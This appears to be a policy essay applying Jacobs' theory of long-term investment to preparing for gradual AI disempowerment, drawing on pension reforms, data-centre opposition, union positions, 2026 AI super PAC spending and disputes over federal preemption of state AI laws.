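A levy to prepare for AI could run into both problems. Its benefits might be 20 years away, as in the Finnish experiment, and voters would have to trust a long series of governments not to spend the money. They would find a promise to preserve human influence harder to trust than a promise to pay pensions, because pensioners can check whether the money has arrived.

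### Where electoral safety could come from

Weak competition is the most obvious source of electoral safety. In *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, Jacques distinguishes two ways it could matter. If short-sighted voters were the only obstacle, a party certain to lose would be as free to propose investments as a party certain to win, and parties in close races would propose the fewest. But a party also needs to stay in office to protect an investment from its successors. In that case, the number of investments it proposes should rise steadily with its chance of governing.

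Jacques examined party manifestos in rich democracies and found this steady rise for technology and infrastructure, much as Furusawa and Lai's model of procrastination would suggest. But parties gave education the most space when competition was fiercest, probably because students, parents and teachers benefit fairly soon. Competition also mattered less where institutions forced parties to share power, since a party that loses an election there can often keep some say over its investments. These results describe what parties promised, which may differ from what governments do.

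Studies of actual policy show the same pattern, with exceptions. According to Ogami, rich democracies with weaker electoral competition tend to have higher petrol taxes, and Swedish local politicians who feel safe in their seats see less conflict between investing and winning votes. But a close race can help an investment that voters already want. Republicans in the US House who had won narrowly were more likely than colleagues in safer seats to support environmental policies at election time.

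Some preparations for AI might therefore survive a close race better than others. Retraining office workers resembles education, because it gives identifiable people something they can use soon. Keeping human staff who could take over from an automated system resembles infrastructure maintenance and probably needs a government with a safer electoral lead. Slow-onset AI risk does not create such a lead, and a government that already has a large majority could just as well use its popularity for something other than preparing for AI.

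A government can also protect itself by making costs less visible. In Jacobs and Matthews's 2008 experiment, delay and distrust had their strongest effects when the researchers encouraged people to think about what the reform would cost them personally. Governments can make costs less noticeable by delaying them. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both scheduled their deepest pension cuts to begin more than a decade after the legislation. This makes a reform safer for the politicians who pass it, but if a government postpones the whole cost, nobody has to invest now.

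Voters would notice a tax on AI companies less than a levy on their own pay, although the companies would notice it. Restricting a use of AI before it becomes common may also lose fewer votes than restricting it afterwards. People are likely to resent losing a cheap service they already use, but may hardly notice one that never arrived. If so, the electoral advantage of acting early shrinks as adoption spreads, and is available mainly while few voters have seen any harm.

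A crisis can protect a government in a different way, by making voters want prevention. Experts had warned repeatedly about weak levees in California's Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. The next year, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support was 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, even though the county would gain little from most of the work.

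Public concern about prevention can fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller, but it was still large. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defences and planned to finish by 1978. It had not finished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

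Slow-onset AI risk is unlikely to produce a crisis of this kind, but a government might make prevention visible without one. In the late 1990s, the American disaster agency FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in these communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways, but it hints that voters may reward preparation they can see in their own town.

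### What opposition to data centres shows about AI

AI has become a local political issue for many Americans through data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Residents in many parts of the country have opposed new ones and commonly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Unlike voters in the disaster research, residents who oppose a planned data centre are trying to prevent a harm before it happens, and they may be giving up tax revenue and construction jobs to do so. Their choice differs from a decision about flood defences in three ways that fit the earlier research. A higher electricity bill is a private cost that arrives every month. A data centre has an address and an owner, so people know whom to blame. And residents who vote to block a building get what they voted for as soon as the restriction takes effect, so they do not have to trust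 a politician to look after their money for 20 years.

Local opposition to data centres is weaker evidence about national politics. People who object to one near their homes would not necessarily re-elect a government that raised taxes to prepare for AI. Their main complaints have little to do with losing influence. A cleaner data centre that paid for its own electricity and used little water would resolve most of them, but its AI systems could replace just as many people.

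Anger about data centres could still give a government some electoral safety, much as Katrina did for Californian flood control. A government could charge data centres for the strain they put on the grid, use part of the money to reduce local bills and put the rest into a fund for workers who later lose wages to AI. Voters would soon get a visible benefit, and the companies would pay most of the cost at first. But politicians might lower bills and neglect the fund. Lower bills would remove the grievance that made the charge popular, and few voters would notice if payments into the fund stopped.

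## How uncertainty about future benefits holds back investment

A government with a safe majority may still reject a long-term investment because it doubts that the benefits will arrive. Jacobs calls this the "problem of prediction" and traces it to the complexity of long-term policy effects. His condition of expected long-term returns requires decision makers to believe, even after allowing for their doubts, that the benefits will justify the cost, which is usually certain.

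### Why doubt grows with distance

Policies that take decades to pay off often depend on a long chain of causes. If a government pays down debt to make the country richer, investors have to move their money into other ventures, and those ventures have to add more to future output than the spending the government gave up would have. Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, illustrated the problem with a one-step policy that has a 75 per cent chance of working. Adding two more steps with the same odds cuts its chance of success to 42 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). This applies only when every step has to succeed, and a policy that could work in several ways would lose less from being complicated.

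Conditions also change while a policy is running. A training scheme may prepare people for jobs that employers no longer offer by the time the trainees are in mid-career. A later government may also cancel the policy, since at least one election usually falls between the cost and the benefit. A large public fund is especially vulnerable because new ministers can spend it on something else. Roads and bridges are safer because they are hard to convert to other uses.

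Each of these doubts further reduces the expected benefit of investing. Suppose the hypothetical country could spend 10 billion crowns on keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. If people lost control of those services, the country would suffer a loss worth 60 billion. Three advisers estimate the programme's expected benefit by multiplying that loss by its probability, the share the programme would prevent, and the chance that later governments continue the programme.

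| | Worried adviser | Undecided adviser | Doubtful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harm | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of the harm prevented | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the programme survives | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Expected benefit | 25.9 billion | 10.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Cost | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The worried and doubtful advisers differ by at most a factor of four on any one estimate, but by a factor of 14 on the expected benefit. The undecided adviser narrowly supports the programme. If she put the probability of the harm at 40 per cent instead of 50, the expected benefit would drop to 8.4 billion and she would oppose it.

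The levy on office workers depends less on predictions about AI, because money in a fund keeps its value even if wages never fall. Its weakness is the political risk that some government will empty the fund before wages are due to start falling. The fund would hold about 17.8 billion by then, but if that risk were 45 per cent, the expected payout would be about 9.8 billion, which is less than the 10 billion office workers would have paid in.

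The table makes the decision look easier than it is, because real advisers may have no sound basis for their percentages. Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from strong uncertainty, where they know too little to assign any. Jacobs, drawing on the economists Arthur Denzau and Douglass North, argues that people judge consequences well when the causes are simple, they have a strong motive to learn, and past choices give them quick, clear feedback. Long-term policy rarely meets any of these conditions, so he expects voters and politicians to rely on shortcuts, such as a vivid recent event or a familiar political idea. As a result, they can have far too much confidence in a policy or far too little.

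Some kinds of uncertainty may even encourage investment. *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, by Bonfiglioli and Gancia, models politicians who neglect policies with future returns because they want to look competent before an election. In the model, greater uncertainty makes politicians less short-sighted, plausibly because voters learn less about a politician's ability from current results when luck has a large effect on those results, so politicians gain less from making them look good. This uncertainty about what current results reveal is different from uncertainty about whether an investment will work, and a government could face both at once.

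### The German pension fund and its successors

A state can finance pensions by collecting each year only what it pays out (pay-as-you-go), or by collecting more at first to build up a fund. Germany chose a fund when it created the world's first public pension scheme in 1889. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, examined records of the officials' private discussions and found that they thought of the scheme as insurance and reasoned like actuaries. He found no sign that they had considered whether a later government might take the money. Within 30 years, political misappropriation had wiped out the fund.

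In 1925 Conservative ministers in Britain proposed a fully funded pension scheme, but an influential committee of civil servants rejected it because they did not trust elected politicians to resist spending the fund. Britain adopted pay-as-you-go instead. Fear of voters does not explain this well, since the ministers, who had to win elections, had proposed the option that cost voters more in the short term, and career officials stopped it.

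By the 1980s Germany had a pay-as-you-go pension system and expected its cost to rise as the population aged. Parliament passed a major reform on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, with support from the governing parties, the main opposition party, unions and employers. The reform raised the retirement age and slowed the growth of pensions, but it did not build a large fund. By the standard that Jacobs applies to Britain's delayed pension cuts, much of the reform shifted a future burden onto pensioners rather than investing in a solution. Reunification then brought East Germans into the system and added costs that the reform's drafters could not have planned for.

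In 2001 another government cut future state pensions modestly and subsidised private retirement savings, known as Riester pensions after the labour minister, Walter Riester. The reform came closer to a policy investment, because savers and taxpayers paid early for benefits that would arrive decades later.

Jacobs presents both reforms as cases in which uncertainty constrained the government. Germany's lost fund may help explain how, since it gave later politicians good reason to doubt that a state could protect a reserve. Private accounts partly avoided that problem because ministers cannot spend them as easily as a public fund, but savers now faced uncertainty about what their accounts would earn. Politics also played a part, as the unions' involvement in the final stages of the 2001 reform limited its benefit cuts.

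A public fund for workers who lose wages to AI would need similar protection from later governments. Governments could copy the legal form of a private account quite easily, but giving each citizen a private share of a tax office's ability to run without AI would be much harder.

### A longer chain for gradual disempowerment

A policy against gradual disempowerment would deliver its full benefit only if five things happened: AI replaced much of people's work and judgement, this weakened their influence, they could not recover it later, the policy worked, and the policy survived changes of government. Someone who gave each of these a 75 per cent chance would put the chance of the full benefit at about 24 per cent.

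The loss might be large enough to justify a policy with much worse odds than that. But if a minister treats permanent disempowerment as an almost unlimited loss, even a 1 per cent chance of preventing it would justify nearly any measure, so she could hardly use the calculation to choose among them.

Even the people most worried about the harm are unsure how to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues state that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A minister could accept their whole argument about the danger and still refuse to pay for a particular policy.

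Expectations about AI can also reduce the returns on investing in people. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and workers will spend less on developing skills they think machines will soon have, even before any automation takes place. A government could pay for the training instead, but it would be just as unsure which skills will remain useful. If it guessed wrong, voters would remember the wasted money the next time a minister proposed a training scheme.

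Familiar ideas about technology will probably influence these judgements. A minister who thinks of AI as another power loom will expect workers to move into new jobs, as they have before. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people at almost any mental task. Past automation supports the minister's view, but it is weak evidence about AI if AI can also do the more complex work.

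### Whether people would lose influence

If wages disappeared, people might live on dividends from companies that use AI or on a basic income, and keep their influence by electing governments and telling managers what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain wealthy in these ways. But they doubt that people would keep making the important economic decisions, because competition discourages close human oversight and AI might do too much work too quickly for anyone to check. A shareholder might then receive a comfortable income from a company without any real say in what it did.

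Ownership would still be worth having. Most shareholders already leave daily decisions to managers, and they can still replace a board that stops serving them. Widely shared ownership could protect people from absolute disempowerment by giving them money for food and housing, even if it did little about relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that owners would lose even the ability to replace whoever or whatever ran their companies. Besides delegating decisions, owners would then have to be unable to judge the company's performance, or unable to enforce their rights when they disliked it.

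AI might also strengthen public institutions. A small parliamentary committee could use it to check a ministry's figures, and a regulator could read every contract instead of a sample. Kulveit and colleagues reply that regulators may adapt more slowly than AI spreads. They add that employers have another reason to automate, because they have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers but face few comparable costs for AI. This second problem is partly a matter of tax law, so governments could correct it. The slow pace of regulators is harder to fix, although AI may speed them up.

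A further objection is that an AI system that follows instructions and answers honestly could warn a government that a policy will weaken its citizens' influence and suggest a better one. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems do what their designers intend is not enough. An honest system might correctly advise every firm to replace its staff, while also warning that everyone would be worse off if all firms did so. No firm could prevent that by keeping its own staff, but a government could by setting a rule for all firms. Good advice would therefore be most useful where the government was still able and willing to act on it.

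The pace of change is also in dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

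If organisations adopt AI slowly, governments have more time to prepare and more ways to influence the outcome, since they can change the rules that organisations follow. That raises the expected returns on some investments. But the same slowness could delay the benefits until well after the next election, and it could hold back protective reforms as much as the adoption of AI. The pace also varies between organisations. A court may take years to let software handle a case, while a delivery company with aggressive competitors might let software plan its routes within a month.

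### What the available measures miss

A government can reasonably wait for better evidence if that evidence will arrive while there is still time to act, so it matters whether anybody is measuring the right thing.

Labour's share of national income is a natural indicator of people's influence, because wages give them spending power and bargaining power. In the United States it has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect it to fall towards zero if AI replaces human work. A steep and lasting fall would support their prediction, but it could also have other causes, such as weaker unions or a few firms gaining more market power. People could also lose influence while the share stayed steady. Bank staff, for example, might keep their jobs and salaries while approving whatever loans the software recommends.

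Employment among young workers might give an earlier warning, because firms can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. Studies published in 2026 have mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in the total number of employees.

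Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) describes Statistics Canada research that found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes. The three findings are compatible if AI has reduced some firms' demand for beginners while a weaker job market has hurt young people more generally. They cover different countries and outcomes, so they don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

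Even a clear effect on jobs would be poor evidence about influence, because a young person who cannot find office work loses income and perhaps bargaining power but can still vote.

Studies of chatbot use, such as *Who's in Charge?*, examine more directly whether people hand over their judgement. Conversation records can show people asking a chatbot to make a personal judgement or write a difficult message for them, but cannot easily show what those people would have done otherwise or whether they followed the advice. Deferring to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend is also weak evidence of whether a public can still change its government's tax policy.

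To measure people's influence directly, a researcher would need to know whether outcomes would change if people wanted something different. This is hard to find out when people are content with the outcomes they have. Suppose officials overrule an automated benefits system in only 1 per cent of cases. They may agree with nearly all its decisions, or they may have stopped checking them. The researcher could plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the officials caught, but this would test one office's vigilance rather than a society's control over its future. Waiting would not necessarily make any of these measures clearer to a government.

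### AI forecasts and electoral terms

The benefits of preventing disempowerment might arrive much sooner than those of a pension reform. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

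The American president elected in November 2028 will be in office in 2030, Patel's date. Erdil's median falls two elections later, in the term of the president elected in 2036. But these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and people could keep their influence for years after machines become capable of replacing them. If organisations took a decade to adapt, serious effects would come around 2040 on Patel's forecast and around 2050 on Erdil's.

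A harm due within two four-year terms is still a long-term problem for a government that faces an election before it can show any benefit. It is easier to address than a pension shortfall 40 years away, because the same party may still be in office to take the credit and successors have fewer chances to cancel the policy. If each election carried a 20 per cent risk of cancellation, a policy would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving two elections and a 33 per cent chance of surviving five.

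A near date also makes some policies useless. A programme that needs ten years to train staff and build institutions cannot prevent a loss that becomes permanent in eight. Forecasts of an earlier date make action more urgent but lower the expected returns on slow investments. A government that agreed with Patel might prefer a rule it could enforce within months, such as requiring a named official to take responsibility for each automated decision, while one that agreed with Erdil would have more reason to pay for training.

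Slow-onset harm may also begin in one term and become irreversible several terms later. Neither Patel's and Erdil's forecasts nor the older ones Gruetzemacher used give the date when it would become irreversible. If a policy did preserve people's influence, most of the benefit would go to people living long afterwards, even if the danger arrived soon.

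## How organised interests choose between investing and shifting the burden

A government that is electorally safe and confident about the benefits of acting still has to decide who will bear a future cost. Jacobs argues that organised groups, such as employers' federations and trade unions, have much more influence over that decision than ordinary voters do. His condition of institutional capacity is met when political institutions stop such groups from shifting the cost to others.

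### Why foresight does not make groups invest

Organised groups pay people to follow policy. An employers' federation will study a forecast of pension costs in 2050 that few voters have heard of, because its members expect to pay those costs, and it has no particular reason to look only as far as the next election. Groups also control things that politicians need soon, including campaign money, help in turning out voters and, for some unions, a say in choosing the party leader. A politician who cares only about the next election may therefore consider costs in 2050 because the groups that support her do.

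But Jacobs expects that even groups with this foresight would rather shift a burden onto others than invest, and that they will prefer investing to doing nothing only if it leaves them better off in the end. An industry that will run short of skilled workers could help pay for training, but it would rather have an immigration law that lets it hire from abroad, since domestic workers would then bear the cost. A taxpayers' association worried about public debt may campaign for a rule that makes taxes hard to raise, so that future spending cuts have to cover the debt.

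Jacobs built on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a group has less to gain from shifting costs if it represents a large part of society. A union of office workers might push its members' losses onto pensioners, but a federation that also represented pensioners would be moving the losses from some of its members to others. Jacobs added that political institutions can restrain even a narrow group by giving the people it wants to burden a way to refuse.

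### When veto points help

A veto point is a place in the political system where a group can block a policy change, such as a second chamber of parliament or a powerful committee. Jacobs argues that veto points can favour painful investments, although scholars usually expect a country with many veto points to have trouble imposing any painful reform. A group has every reason to block a reform that would only hurt it, but it may accept the burden of an investment that will also benefit it.

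If a crown counts the same in every year, a pension cut in the hypothetical country would save office workers all 18 billion crowns they expect to lose, and the levy would save them about 7.8 billion after they had paid for it. Suppose each body whose consent the government needs has an 80 per cent chance of approving the pension cut and a 95 per cent chance of approving the levy, and the government does nothing if the plan fails at any stage. The table shows how much the union can expect to save its members by backing each plan.

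| Bodies that must agree | Backing the pension cut | Backing the levy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 billion | 7.4 billion |
| 2 | 11.5 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 3 | 9.2 billion | 6.7 billion |
| 4 | 7.4 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 5 | 5.9 billion | 6.0 billion |

The union switches to the levy only when five bodies have to agree. By then the levy's chance of passing has dropped from 95 to 77 per cent. If the levy were as hard to pass as the pension cut, the union would never prefer it, however many bodies had to agree. Jacobs' claim therefore depends on people resisting a shifted burden much harder than they resist an investment.

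What a government does also depends on its electoral safety. If it feared the voters and groups could block any attempt to shift the burden, it would probably do nothing.

### The British and American pension reforms

Margaret Thatcher's government originally proposed an investment. It wanted to abolish the earnings-related state pension for people retiring after 2010 and make workers save in an employer's scheme or a private account instead. This would have cost the Treasury £1 billion in the first year and added 3 percentage points to the payroll taxes of firms that ran their own pension schemes. By 2033 it would have saved £26 billion a year at 1985 prices.

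Unions and welfare groups objected, but they had little influence over a Conservative cabinet with a huge majority. Employers had far more influence, and they objected to the early cost. Their opposition strengthened the position of the Treasury, which had disliked the plan from the start. The 1986 reform instead cut future state pensions and made private accounts voluntary. It reduced long-term pension costs for employers and other taxpayers by more than half, and cost no more than about £1 billion over its first five years.

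American politicians had less room to choose. In 1977 Social Security was close to running out of money, and its projected shortfall over the next 75 years was equivalent to 8 percentage points of payroll tax. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts. President Carter and Democratic leaders in the House wanted to use general tax revenue, which came more heavily from business and the affluent. Each side had enough allies in Congress to stop the other, so they settled for an option that was nobody's first choice. Congress passed a record tax increase that year by quickly raising payroll taxes.

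The same thing happened in 1983. The Democratic House blocked President Reagan's attempt to cut benefits, while the Republican Senate and White House blocked the Democrats' attempt to use general revenue. The compromise brought forward tax rises, taxed the benefits of better-off retirees and delayed an inflation adjustment by six months. These changes were worth over 0.5% of GDP in the years through 1989, and officials projected that they would keep the system solvent until 2060. The law also gradually raised the retirement age from 2000, which Jacobs counts as delayed redistribution.

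### How far the cases support Jacobs

Two countries and three main reforms are too few to show how often groups behave like this. Jacobs also chose cases in which governments had some protection from voters. That made it easier to see what groups did with the opportunity, but it also means we cannot tell from these cases whether veto points matter more than electoral safety.

A crisis could also explain the difference between the countries, since both American reforms came when Social Security was about to run out of money and Britain faced no such emergency. Jacobs answers that a crisis explains why politicians acted but not why they chose to invest, and he points to a 1998 Canadian reform that involved a large investment, several veto points and no immediate shortage of money. The stronger evidence comes from within each case. In the United States, business and labour both first asked for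 ways to shift the burden, and accepted the tax rise only after those had failed.

The British case is harder to interpret. Workers and employers shared pension contributions equally, and forecasters expected the total to rise from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033. An employer's share would therefore have risen by just over 4 percentage points. A firm asked to pay 3 points immediately to avoid that slow increase might have refused even if it had no way to shift the cost. Concentrated power did not by itself prevent investment, because Thatcher could probably have imposed her original plan if her business allies had wanted it.

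Veto points can also stop politicians from maintaining an investment. Officials expected the 1977 reform to close Social Security's deficit for 50 years, but a weak economy left the programme nearly insolvent again by 1982. The 1983 projection has not held either. According to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032, when income will cover 78 per cent of promised benefits. If Congress let the retirement and disability funds share their money, they would last until the third quarter of 2034, about 26 years short of the 1983 projection, and income would then cover 83 per cent of benefits.

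Social Security's trustees blame this year's deterioration in its long-term finances on lower assumptions about births and immigration and on a 2025 tax law that reduced its income. They say that acting sooner would give lawmakers more options and the public more time to prepare. The programme's costs have exceeded its income since 2021, yet Congress has not closed the gap. Apparently, groups that can stop each other from shifting a burden can also wait a long time before agreeing to share it.

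Jacobs set out to explain what governments chose given what they expected, so a missed projection does not refute his argument. The reforms built a large reserve, and the retirement fund still held about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2025. Some critics argue that Social Security's surpluses allowed the government to borrow more for other purposes, a claim Jacobs regards as contested. If they are right, the country as a whole invested less than the fund's accounts suggest.

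### Who would pay to preserve people's influence

Applying Jacobs' theory to slow-onset AI risk is an inference. The likely costs and benefits depend on the policy, but a serious attempt to preserve people's influence would probably affect organised interests.

| Group | Possible costs now | Possible benefits later |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Taxes, testing, delayed releases | Less public hostility, fewer emergency restrictions |
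| Firms that adopt AI | Wages for staff they could replace | Staff who can take over when software fails, customers with wages to spend |
| Consumers | Higher prices, slower services | Jobs, public services that still answer to them |
| Workers | Levies, slower growth in wages | Income and bargaining power |
| Governments | Business lost to faster-automating rivals | A broad tax base, citizens' cooperation |

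The pension cases differ from gradual disempowerment because business and labour both expected to suffer if Congress did nothing. An AI developer may expect to do very well if governments do nothing. In that case it has no future burden to shift and no reason to accept the burden of an investment, however many veto points the political system has. Jacobs accepts that his argument does not cover long-term problems that leave well-organised groups unharmed.

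Firms that adopt AI have more mixed incentives. A retailer whose customers were losing their wages to automation would gain from a rule that bound every employer, but it would gain even more if the rule exempted it.

### Divided unions

Unions are the most obvious organised group with something to lose, but they have not agreed on what to do. In *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (2026), Hsu and Martin report that some unions are concentrating on protections for workers, while the building trades are already benefiting from the data centre boom. An electricians' union whose members wire data centres has the kind of narrow interest Olson described, since it has good reason to want more data centres even if the software they run later replaces office staff.

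Other parts of the labour movement are asking for broader protection. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, has urged policymakers to put AI safety first. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored workplace AI bills that the state's governor signed in September 2026.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need countervailing power as employers introduce AI. It is part of a series produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the first brief in that series recommended stronger unemployment insurance. Such insurance would be a policy investment if employers and workers built up a fund before layoffs came, but the government would be redistributing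 the loss if it waited and then taxed people who still had jobs.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* covers sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry, and boards that set industry-wide standards. Sectoral bargaining could bind every shop, so none could undercut the others by replacing its cashiers first. It would also make unions somewhat more like Olson's broad groups.

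Even a strong union can shift the burden within the workforce. It could negotiate a contract that protects all current staff but lets the employer stop hiring. Young people who had never joined the union would then lose the chance of a job. Voters would find this loss hard to notice because the employer would not have to dismiss anyone.

### Political money in the 2026 elections

The companies most likely to bear the costs of regulation have spent heavily on politics, mainly through super PACs. These American political funds may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The network supports light regulation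 and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has significant industry backing. The AI developer Anthropic promised it $20 million in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped to punish Bores, who lost, but it did not obviously gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

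The networks then mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the general election, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the funds had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

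The 2026 elections only partly support Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that companies will turn profits from automation into political victories. But companies can still influence legislation when the candidates they back lose. Money spent in safe seats can help a company get a hearing from the people who will write the next AI bill, and voters see much less of this lobbying than of campaign advertising.

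### The fight over state laws

The most important institutional dispute is about preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were seeking support for language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

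In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise that combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a later version, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

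Developers would accept federal audits, which they might otherwise resist, in return for escaping a growing collection of state rules. The threat of stricter state laws gives them a reason to bargain, much as fear of a bailout from general taxes gave business groups a reason to bargain over pensions in 1977. A federal law that removed the threat without imposing much in return would give developers less reason to bargain.

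State legislatures give unions and safety groups another place to win protections when Congress does nothing. They are not veto points in this dispute, because they cannot stop Congress from acting. Veto points inside Congress help preserve state protections, since opponents of preemption need to block it at only one stage, but they also hold up federal safety rules.

In September 2026, an AI safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing seemed to be the only one with a chance of progress before 2027, according to sources Gold cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to a Newsquawk headline (2026) that cited Punchbowl's sources. If that account is accurate, Anthropic had the kind of influence British employers had in 1986, also without a formal veto.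 In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the varied state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had asked for tough rules that would apply to itself. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting* (2026). It also proposed letting governments block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines linked to a developer's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only a handful of the largest developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company can support such rules out of concern about safety, out of self-interest because its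 rivals would have to obey them too, or both.

The draft bill that Politico published in October was narrower. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

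Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so Charlie Bullock of the legal group LawAI expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

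Gradual disempowerment could never meet the draft's test for blocking a model, because no single model causes it, the harm is not imminent, and it does not begin with a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. This limit is reasonable for an emergency power, since few people would want officials to ban a product because it might contribute to a loss of human influence in 2045. But if Congress passed such a law, its members might feel that they had dealt with AI risk, and groups that wanted a levy or staffing rules would have to start again.

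Developers also disagree about state laws. Anthropic supported an AI safety bill in Massachusetts that OpenAI objected to, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A divided industry has more trouble shifting the burden, because politicians who want to regulate can find at least one large company to support them. These disputes are mainly about catastrophic risks, however, and the division might disappear if Congress proposed taxing all developers to help people who lost their jobs.

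### How the burden could be moved

Workers bear most of the cost of automation by default. Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, a firm that replaces its staff keeps the savings, and the staff have to look for other work. Some powerful groups therefore benefit when governments do nothing, whereas British employers needed a change in the law to cut their future pension costs.

New laws could shift the burden further. A parliament could exempt developers from liability for economic harm and leave later taxpayers to support people who lost their wages. It could also give today's employees a guaranteed income from a fund that future entrants to the labour market would have to fill. Neither law would reduce the total loss, though both would look far-sighted because they prepare for a future problem.

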